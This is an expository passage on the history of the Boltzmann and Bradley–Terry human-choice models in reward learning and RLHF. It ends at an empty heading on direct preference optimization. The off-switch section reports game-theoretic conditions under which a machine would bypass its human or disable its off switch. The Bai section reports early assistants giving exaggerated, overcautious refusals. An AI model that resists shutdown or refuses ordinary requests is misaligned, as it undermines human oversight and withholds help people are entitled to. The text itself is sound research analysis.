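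In a version with four recipes, pairs in which the simulated human taught made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when that human made softmax errors. When the simulated human did not teach, the rate was about 70% if it was perfectly rational and 40% if it was noisy. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people and found some signs of teaching, but they called it very preliminary.

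### The human at the off switch

Later in 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and the same two colleagues applied this approach to a machine's shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a machine has a plan worth U to the human. U may be negative, and the machine may be unsure of its value. The machine can carry out the plan at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the plan and wait while the human, who knows U, either lets it proceed or presses the off switch.

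If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The plan goes ahead when U is positive and stops when U is negative, so the human's decision works as free information. If the machine thinks that U could have either sign, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allowed for mistakes with this human policy:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β′))

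Switching off yields 0, so U is also the difference in value between the two outcomes. This makes the formula σ((U − 0)/β′), a Bradley–Terry comparison between the plan and an outcome worth 0. The coefficient β′ is the inverse of the β used in the rest of this literature (β′ = 1/β), so the human chooses perfectly when β′ = 0, and the choice is nearly a coin toss when β′ is very large.

Suppose a machine is certain that U = 1 and faces a human with β′ = 1, who allows the plan with probability 0.73. Waiting is worth 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73, and acting at once is worth 1, so the machine does better by bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a machine that is certain of U has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. As an example, they say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler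 an off switch.

The answer changes when U is uncertain, for example if it is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The average is still 1, so acting at once is still worth 1, but the human can now prevent the loss when U is −1. The table gives the expected value of waiting.

| Human | Machine certain that U = 1 | U equally likely to be 3 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (β′ near 0) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| β′ = 1 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
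| β′ = 3 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Coin toss (β′ very large) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, waiting is better than acting as long as β′ is below about 2.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for the incentive to wait when the machine's uncertainty follows a normal distribution. The incentive equals the variance of U times the average slope of the human's response, minus the product of the absolute value of U's mean and the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty favors waiting, and so does a human whose decisions track U closely.

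A designer cannot just make the machine as uncertain as possible. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was more likely to wait for the human's decision but produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. "The Off-Switch Game" also notes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information in the game. If the machine could learn about U another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide.

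The exponential form makes errors rare when the stakes are high. With β′ = 1, a human facing a plan worth −10 lets it proceed about once in 22,000 times. This fits a person who understands the consequences and is careless only about small things. The toddler, however, fails because he does not understand the situation, and an adult faced with a complicated technical plan might fail for the same reason. A higher β′ can represent such failures, but it also makes the person's small decisions nearly random.

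Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that softmax choice and normally distributed beliefs are often not natural assumptions. They showed that to decide whether to wait, the machine needs only the probability that U is positive, the average gain and loss, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. In the example with U equal to 3 or −1, the softmax human with β′ = 1 is right 95% of the time about the gain and 73% of the time about the loss. If the human were right 73% of the time about both, waiting would be worth only 0.96, and the machine should act without asking. The case for waiting in that example therefore depends on assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

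The shape of the noise seems to matter less. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replaced the logistic noise with normal noise, as in Thurstone's model, and had the machine learn the human's utility from pairwise preferences. They again found that a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Both kinds of noise make large mistakes rare, so the objection about people who misunderstand the plan still stands.

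The machine's designer has to supply β′ or some other description of the human, and an error in either direction can lead the machine to make the worse choice. Suppose again that U is 3 or −1 with equal probability. If β′ is set to 1 but the person's true value is 3, the machine will wait and get 0.89 on average, when acting would have brought 1. If β′ is set to 3 but the true value is 1, the machine will act without waiting for the person's decision. The plan will be harmful half the time, and the person would have stopped it in 73% of those cases.

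## From demonstrations to comparisons, 2017–2020

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task. A taxi driver can demonstrate a good route, but it is hard to demonstrate a backflip for a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg. Most people can still tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced a training method in which raters compare pairs of short video clips. Developers later adapted the method to language models.

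### Why comparisons

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) ran into the same obstacle in robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, they note that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving maneuver. Even a skilled demonstrator may show the wrong behavior. Someone who drives fast, for example, may still want a cautious car. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine, and that a system learning from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator.

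Another option is to ask for scores. In TAMER, which Lambert describes as one of the first methods to resemble modern RLHF, people scored an agent's actions and the system learned a reward model from the scores. But raters have to keep to the same scale. Someone who gives a mediocre clip 7 out of 10 at the start of a session may give a similar clip 4 after seeing better ones. Comparing two clips doesn't require remembering earlier answers. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on robotics tasks, though they report this as their experience and give no figures on rater consistency.

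The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration chosen from 1,000 possible trajectories (sequences of states and actions) could carry about ten. For this reason, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues called learning from preferences alone very inefficient in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), and they combined the two kinds of data. Comparisons are quick to make, however. Christiano's raters averaged three to five seconds per pair.

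### Fitting a reward to clips

Christiano and colleagues run three processes in parallel. The policy acts in its environment and trains on the current reward estimate, the system sends pairs of clips of that behavior to a rater, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The rater can choose the left or right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell".

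The reward model r̂ gives a number to each step of a clip, based on what the agent observed and did. Adding these up gives each clip a total, R₁ or R₂, and the human model is

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the totals as rewards. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so if one clip is better by 0.1 at every step, the totals differ by 2.5 and the predicted probability that the rater prefers it is 92%. A difference of 0.1 on a single step would give 52%. The sum has no discount factor, which assumes that raters do not care when in the clip something happens.

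Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

−Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 preferred to 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 preferred to 1)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. If the rater picks clip 1, then μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, and the term is the same as in maximum likelihood. For a tie, both are one half. The loss on a tie is lowest when the totals are equal, where it is 0.69, and it rises to 1.55 at a gap of 3, so a tie pulls the two totals together. The system discards "can't tell" answers.

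The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, so splitting the vote is a workaround. A year earlier, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues had given "about equal" its own probability in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*. That probability peaks when the two options have equal cost and falls with the square of the difference. Both methods treat a person's hesitation as evidence that the gap between the options is small.

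After fitting the reward, Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, because comparisons leave its scale undetermined. The rescaling also removes one effect of noisy raters. If hurried raters halve every difference in the fitted reward, the rescaled reward is the same as for careful raters, so training optimizes the policy for it just as strongly.

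### Results and ablations

The main experiments used tasks that already have a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They also built a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic answers, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behavior that usually leads to reward later. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Qbert, the agent never got past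 the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The human results come from a single run per task.

In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The game rewards the agent for passing cars, which it rarely does by random exploration, and the raters favored any progress toward passing one. They were judging what the behavior would lead to, whereas the formula assumes that they add up the reward within the clip, so the mismatch helped in this case.

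The method also produced behavior for which no reward function existed. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Christiano and colleagues gave this feedback themselves.

Raters in the benchmark tasks, by contrast, received instructions on what to value. The instructions for the one-legged robot put movement to the right first and used height to break ties. A rater who picked the slower robot had probably made a mistake, so it was reasonable to treat variation in answers as error. Treating it that way is harder to justify when raters apply their own standards.

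Ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, tested several of the reward-fitting choices with synthetic answers:

- Comparing single frames instead of clips made a large difference on the robotics tasks, where matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame.
- Fitting the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip, instead of to comparisons, worked much worse on the robotics tasks, probably because reward sizes varied so much. On Atari, where the rewards were clipped, neither approach was consistently better.
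- Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. In Pong it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and so played endless volleys.
- The system normally asked about pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The second result supports comparisons over scores for a reason unrelated to people, since comparisons were easier to learn from even though the synthetic rater could have given perfectly consistent scores. None of these experiments could test the exponential form, because the synthetic rater never makes a mistake. They show that a softmax model can learn a useful reward from an error-free rater, just as Ramachandran and Amir's simulations had shown for experts whose errors were not softmax errors.

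### The 10% noise term

Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, as in *The Off-Switch Game*, mistakes all but vanish as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues did not think their raters were like this. People, they argued, have a constant probability of error that does not fall to zero even when the difference is extreme. They therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows the formula:

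P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(g) + 0.05

where g is the gap between the two totals. Half of the random answers go to each clip, which is where the 0.05 comes from. The predicted probability now stays between 5% and 95% however large the gap is.

The change matters most when a rater picks the clip that the reward model scores lower. The loss on such a contrary label, in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the label's predicted probability. The table also gives the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly one contrary label pushes the two totals toward each other.

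| Gap | Loss, plain formula | Loss, with 10% noise | Slope, plain formula | Slope, with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

With the noise term, the loss from a contrary label never exceeds ln 20, or about 3 nats. Under the plain formula, the loss keeps growing with the gap and reaches 10 nats at a gap of 10. The most surprising labels also produce the largest gradients under the plain formula. With the noise term, the gradient peaks at about 0.63, near a gap of 1.5, and then shrinks, so a contrary label at a gap of 10 has almost no effect on training.

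Suppose raters slip at this rate when they compare a robot that runs with one that lies on its back. The running robot wins about 95 times in 100, however much better it is. The plain formula turns 95 wins into a gap of 2.94, and it gives about the same gap for every other lopsided pair. The noise term removes this limit on large gaps, but it makes their estimates very sensitive to a few answers. With the noise term, 94 wins in 100 give a gap of 4.49, and 95 wins give no finite estimate.

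Kaufmann and colleagues compare the assumption to Huber's contamination model in robust statistics, in which most of the data follow the assumed distribution and a small share come from another. Here the small share consists of fair coin tosses, so the model accounts for careless clicks but not for mistakes that favor one kind of clip. If 5% of raters sincerely prefer the robot on its back, the model also can't distinguish their choices from careless clicks, and the fitted reward will not reflect their preference.

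The modified rule is no longer strictly a Boltzmann rule. If A scores 2 higher than B and B scores 2 higher than C, the modified rule gives A an 84% chance of beating B and B an 84% chance of beating C. Luce's product rule would then require A to beat C 97% of the time, but the modified rule gives 93%.

Christiano and colleagues give no measured error rate to support the 10% figure. They list the noise term among the changes that helped in early experiments and say they analyze these changes in their ablations, but none of the reported ablations removes it. The argument for the term is plausible, since anyone can press the wrong key, but the size of its effect is unknown.

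### Where the formula came from

Christiano and colleagues credit their likelihood to Bradley and Terry. They describe it as a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule, named after Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, and compare differences in reward to differences in chess players' Elo ratings. They do not derive it from maximum-entropy IRL or cite the paper by Ziebart and colleagues. They mention IRL as the method to use when demonstrations are available.

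Christiano and colleagues' method builds most closely on earlier work in preference-based reinforcement learning, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to two groups working independently in 2011. One group, led by Riad Akrour, later had people compare whole trajectories in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach at a larger scale. Their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, that paper used Thurstone's model of human choice. The logistic form was therefore not the only one used in this field.

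"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) says its method could be seen as a specific instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a human and a machine, in which the human can only state preferences. The description fits the setting, but the likelihood uses nothing from the theory of that game. The loss function treats each answer as a simple report of which clip the rater thinks is better, and does not model answers chosen to teach the machine.

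Sadigh and colleagues, working in robotics, developed a similar method, citing earlier work on label ranking. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes it in full. The reward of a trajectory is w·φ, where φ lists the trajectory's features and w lists their unknown weights, and the probability of each answer is again the logistic function of the reward gap. The system keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of training a network. To speed up the calculation, an approximation leaves a weight vector's probability unchanged if the vector gives the person's chosen trajectory the higher reward. A vector that gives the other trajectory a reward higher by 1 keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of its probability. The system chooses each question so that either answer will remove as much probability as possible.

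In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that this approach converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them. They then ran a study with real users. Faster convergence matters in robotics because one person may have time for only a few dozen questions.

Bıyık and Sadigh restrict w to a length of at most 1, arguing that w and any positive multiple of it yield the same preferences. This is true of a person who never errs, but in the softmax model, doubling w also makes the person more reliable, so the restriction limits how reliable a person the model can represent. If the features of two trajectories differ by a vector of length 2, their rewards differ by at most 2, and the model predicts that even the most careful person will choose the higher-reward trajectory no more than 88% of the time.

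### Reward-rational choice

The formal link between demonstrations and comparisons came in 2020. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating many kinds of human behavior as a choice from a set of options, which may be explicit or only implied. A grounding function ψ translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the robot's reward function applies to it. When each option corresponds to one trajectory, the human model is

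P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories on display. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have shown, and with β = 1 the formula becomes the path model of Ziebart and colleagues.

Pressing an off switch fits the same pattern. The person chooses between pressing it, which corresponds to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing, which corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. If the person presses it, the robot can infer that they prefer the first trajectory to the second, and use that preference in other situations.

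Going from a demonstration to a comparison removes all but two terms from the sum but, by Luce's axiom, leaves the odds between those two options unchanged. One reward function can therefore explain both kinds of data. Near-duplicates cause trouble here, as in the bus example, because a demonstrator's choice set may contain thousands of trajectories that hardly differ.

Jeon and colleagues note that the designer may guess an implied set of options wrongly. For example, the designer might assume that a driver rejected the tunnel when the driver never considered it. With a comparison, the designer knows exactly which options the person saw, and this advantage holds however hard the task is to demonstrate.

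Demonstrations and comparisons may need different values of β even though they share a formula. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues argue that comparisons may be much easier to answer than demonstrations are to give, which would call for a higher β for comparisons. They also observe that Christiano and colleagues left β out, in effect setting it to 1.

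The value of β affects which kind of data is worth collecting. In grid-world simulations with a human who never erred, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best early on, when the machine had little information, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues simulated noisier people and found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at low β, even when β is the same for both. A clumsy demonstration is a choice from a vast set of mostly bad options, so it may reveal very little about what the person wanted.

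### A human who is good enough on average

Jeon and colleagues also offered a reason to expect the exponential form. They started from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They represented such a person by an average shortfall ε, so that

average reward of the person's choices = reward of the best option − ε

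Many choice distributions have the same average reward. Jeon and colleagues picked the one with the highest entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues had done for paths. The calculation is the same, except that it constrains the average reward instead of the feature averages. The constraint's multiplier is β, so P(c) is proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))). The shortfall determines β. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person who falls short by 0.27 on average chooses the better one 73% of the time, so β is 1. A shortfall of 0.12 gives β = 2, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0.

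The path model constrained feature averages to match the observed ones, and the reward weights came out as multipliers. Here the reward is given and only its average is constrained, so the result describes a person with a known reward and a known level of skill. This makes it a more natural basis for a human model.

Jeon and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and anything worth at least 1 is good enough, Simon's satisficer might toss a coin between the first two, averaging 1.5, and would never take the worst. A Boltzmann chooser with the same average takes the best option 62% of the time and the worst 12%. The maximum-entropy derivation gives the least committal guess about someone's choices when the designer knows only their average value. If the designer knows anything else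 about how people fail, the same principle requires a different distribution.

The derivation also applies to one set of options at a time and gives no reason for β to be the same across sets. Suppose someone's average shortfall is 0.27 on every pair. When the gap between the options is 1, they err 27% of the time and β is 1. When the gap is 10, they err 2.7% of the time and β is 0.36. If β were still 1 at that gap, they would err only once in 22,000 comparisons. Reward-model training uses a single β for all pairs, and that assumption needs a separate justification.

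### Descent or convergence

One account of this history traces the likelihood in RLHF to inverse reinforcement learning, with comparisons as its simplest case, while the other holds that separate fields arrived at the same formula. Ghosal and colleagues favor the second. They write that several groups with different motivations, including Christiano and colleagues, "converged" on the Boltzmann distribution, and that the move to comparisons drew on how economists look at preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the preference loss as maximum likelihood for a binary logit model, the two-option case of McFadden's model, with clips as the alternatives.

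Convergence explains the formula better than descent does. Christiano and colleagues credit it to statisticians and psychologists, and Ziebart and colleagues had derived the same exponential from maximum entropy without citing Luce. The case for descent is stronger for the problem that the formula solves, because Christiano and colleagues present comparisons as a way around the limits of demonstrations and place their work within the cooperative game.

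In robotics the two lines of work are harder to separate. Anca Dragan co-wrote the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off switch, and those by Holladay, Sadigh and Jeon and their colleagues. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a poster on driving research by Sadigh, Dragan and others, uses a "noisily optimal" human driver whose actions have probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. Applying that assumption to a driver's answers instead of actions would have been a short step. Jeon and colleagues thank Hadfield-Menell for his views on how demonstrations relate to comparisons, and Christiano for comments on the manuscript, so the two lines were in contact by 2020. Their framework shows that the methods are mathematically compatible, but that isn't evidence of how the methods developed historically.

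RLHF did not inherit its likelihood from maximum-entropy IRL, and the support for that method does not establish how often a rater picks the worse of two clips. Its entropy argument concerned the average features of paths, and its taxi data concerned routes through Pittsburgh. The fact that several groups settled on the same rule is also weak evidence for it, because they had a practical reason to do so. Kaufmann and colleagues call the Boltzmann model's closed form, which makes its gradients easy to compute, a particularly compelling reason for its popularity. Ramachandran and Amir chose the rule partly because it was easy to reason with. Christiano and colleagues adopted it from the literature, then modified it because they doubted what it implied about large gaps in reward.

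## The likelihood enters language-model training, 2019–2023

In their work on video clips, Christiano and colleagues added up the reward over the steps of each clip and assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI and then Anthropic adapted the method to text between 2019 and 2022 and left both features out of their loss functions. They also pooled the choices of many raters, with no term for which rater made each choice. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train a language model on the Bradley–Terry likelihood without a separate reward model.

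### The best of four texts

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two asked it to continue a passage from a book, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. The other two asked for summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Raters saw four candidate texts and picked the best, which made better use of the time they spent reading the prompt. If the rater picks text b in response to prompt x, the loss is

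−log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))]

where the sum runs over the four texts. This is the softmax rule with β = 1, and it relies on IIA. Two near-duplicates among the four would split the votes of the raters who like them, as the red and blue buses split the bus riders, and the fitted reward for each would come out too low.

The reward model gives one score to a whole text. The video version scored every step and assumed that raters add up the scores. That would poorly describe how people judge prose, since one false sentence can ruin a good summary. A single score can reflect that, but it does not show which parts of the text raised or lowered it.

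Without the noise term, an accidental click on a much worse text again produces a loss that grows without limit as the gap between the two predicted rewards widens. Ziegler and colleagues trained for only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting. This may have partly made up for the missing noise term, because a network trained on each label only once has little chance to build up extreme gaps. Their controlled experiment could not show the effect of rater errors, because its simulated rater always picked the text with the higher true reward.

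Agreement between people was low, though random picks among four texts would agree only 25% of the time. The paper's main text reports that the authors agreed with the raters 38% of the time on the cheerful continuations and 46% on the Reddit summaries. An appendix gives those same figures for agreement between raters, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between authors and raters. The appendix is probably right, since it reports a smaller margin of error for the agreement between raters, as expected from the larger set of queries that several raters answered. Pairs of authors agreed 62% of the time on the continuations and 61% on the summaries.

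### Pairs of summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked mainly with Reddit posts and showed raters two summaries at a time, so their loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. They credit this approach to the field of learning to rank, which works on problems such as ordering search results.

The raters marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the loss uses only which summary they preferred. A rater who was certain therefore counts the same as one who could barely decide, and the reward model can learn how much better one summary is only from how often raters preferred each side in similar pairs.

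Stiennon and colleagues used confidence and rater identity outside the loss. For each rater, they worked out the confidence level above which that person's answers should match the researchers' 80% of the time, and they used only the answers above that level to choose between reward models. They still trained on the other answers because they had found that low-confidence labels helped, though less than high-confidence ones. Leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not help either.

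In the training data, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time and with the researchers about 73% of the time. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. On the comparisons the researchers labeled most heavily, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73%.

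Agreement between raters rose from 46% in 2019 to 72% in 2020, mostly because they chose between two texts instead of four. Suppose that one text in four stands out and the other three are equally good. Two raters will agree 46% of the time if each picks the best text with probability 65%, which requires a reward gap of 1.70. With two options, 72% agreement requires a gap of 1.60. By this rough measure, raters were about as consistent with each other in both projects. Their agreement with the researchers did improve, from the equivalent of a gap of 1.35 to one of at least 1.65. Stiennon and colleagues had trained raters in the researchers' standards and given them regular feedback, so one would expect this agreement to rise.

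### Rankings

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same loss to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the model's outputs, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The loss averages over all of them:

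−[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, higher) − r(x, lower))

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response in a ranking of K appeared in K − 1 pairs. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch.

The formula still treats the pairs in a ranking as separate judgments. For three responses A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater who judged each pair separately would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 13% of the time. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so data built from rankings will always look consistent within each prompt, even if the same people would have contradicted themselves on separate pairs.

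The raters whose data trained the model agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

### Two standards in one reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model at Anthropic on two kinds of human judgment. In one task, raters asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons from the first task and 44,000 from the second.

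A reward model trained on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so the two standards often conflict. A reward model trained on both kinds did well on both. This is possible because the raters applied the two standards in different conversations, and the reward model's score depends on the conversation as well as the reply.

The likelihood does not determine how much helpfulness a policy should give up for harmlessness. Many of the early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness, where a simple refusal scores well, and too little for helpfulness. They partly corrected this by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The trade-off therefore depended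 on the mix of prompts as well as on any preferences the raters had expressed.

Raters also indicated how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues removed the comparisons at the weakest level and gave all the others equal weight. This removed ties, which Christiano and colleagues had counted as half a vote each way. Early in the project, roughly 20 raters produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers decided whom to keep mainly by the quality of their writing. Raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally reliable and every pair had the same reward gap, this rate would correspond to a gap of 1.13.

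| Paper | What raters provided | What the loss uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | The best of four texts | The winner, in a softmax over four scores |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Confidence on a nine-point scale | The winner of each pair |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking of four to nine responses | The winner of every pair in the ranking |
| Bai and colleagues | A choice and its strength | The winner of each pair, without the weakest preferences |

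None of the four versions has a noise term, a sum over time steps or a term for the rater's identity.

### What 73% agreement can mean

The figure of about 73% from 2020 and 2022 is the rate at which two raters agree, which differs from the share of raters who pick the winner. Suppose that all pairs of responses are alike and that every rater picks the better response with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

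p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p = 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.65. On this reading, each rater makes a mistake on about one comparison in six.

The same equation fits raters who never make mistakes. If 84% of people firmly prefer response A and 16% firmly prefer B, two people picked at random agree 73% of the time, and maximum likelihood again gives a gap of 1.65.

Researchers could separate error from taste by asking the same raters about the same pairs twice, or by recording who gave each label and looking for patterns across pairs. Suppose the dissenting 16% choose the shorter answer in each of two pairs. A rater who judges both pairs will choose the shorter answer twice with probability 0.16², or 2.6%, if dissent is random error, but with probability 16% if the dissenters are people who consistently prefer short answers.

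Most of the data allow no such check on individual pairs. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. collected a single label for most comparisons, to save money or to cover more comparisons. Ziegler et al. had five different raters answer 5% of the queries, so the repeated labels measure agreement between raters, not the consistency of any one rater.

Collecting more ratings per pair does not reveal whether raters disagree because of error or taste. Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer among three raters and found that agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally difficult and everyone picked the better summary 83% of the time, a majority of three would pick it 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time. That is close to the observed figure, but the result would also be 78% if the disagreement came from an 83-to-17 split in taste.

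The rise in agreement does count against another possibility, that raters are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. If they were unanimous on 44% of pairs, overall agreement would also be 72%, but polling three raters would not raise it.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could predict the choices of new raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four groups at a time and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new raters and 72.4% on the raters used for training. This suggests that no group had very unusual preferences. The result doesn't rule out firm disagreement among individuals, because a reward model that always predicts the choice of an 84% majority will be as accurate on new raters as on the training raters if both split in the same way.

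Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed errors, which would mean that much of the original disagreement was not about taste. It may also have led the researchers to adopt a common standard, which raters working alone could not do.

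### What the loss assumes about raters

For a rater who chooses response y₁ over y₂, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Read as a description of people, it makes the following assumptions:

- All raters share one reward. The function r depends on the prompt and the response, and not on who is judging. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average rater's preference is always the right target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.
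- All raters are equally reliable. No coefficient multiplies the reward gap, so β is 1 for everyone, although Stiennon and colleagues found that some raters were clearly more proficient than others.
- Errors are independent. Adding up the log terms amounts to multiplying the probabilities of separate answers. This is wrong for pairs taken from one person's ranking, and for any misunderstanding that several raters share.
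- Only the reward gap affects how often raters err. It is the sole input to σ, so the formula makes no extra allowance for pairs that are hard to judge.
- Errors vanish at large gaps, where the 10% noise term had kept them at about one in 20.
- A response has the same score whatever it is compared with, which is IIA, and the scores put all responses in a consistent order. If raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C by a larger margin than either.
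- Raters see everything that matters. The function r scores the response itself, but raters can judge only what they notice. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Many of the prompts that Ouyang's raters judged came from OpenAI's customers, and the raters could not see how anyone would use the responses.
- Raters answer sincerely. The formula leaves no room for a rater who wants to finish quickly or to influence what happens next. In Bai's interface, the chosen reply also continued the conversation. In early versions of the harmlessness task, raters had to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one, and some found this confusing.

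A result from 2019 may violate several of these assumptions. Ziegler and colleagues' raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, though the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The raters had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some raters checked mainly for copying because it is a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate. The loss treats choices made with this shortcut the same as choices that reflect a preference.

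Bai and colleagues tested the logistic curve on comparisons that the reward model had not seen. They grouped the comparisons by the gap in score between the two replies and measured how often people had preferred the higher-scoring one. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the results lay very close to the curve. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, and calibration was worse at high scores.

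This calibration supports using the scores to predict raters' choices on similar data. It is weaker evidence about how raters choose, because training adjusts the scores until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. If raters make errors 5% of the time even on the easiest pairs, a well-calibrated model will give those pairs a score gap that predicts 5% errors. The calibration plot would then look perfect even though the assumption that errors vanish as the score gap grows would be false.

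### Direct preference optimization

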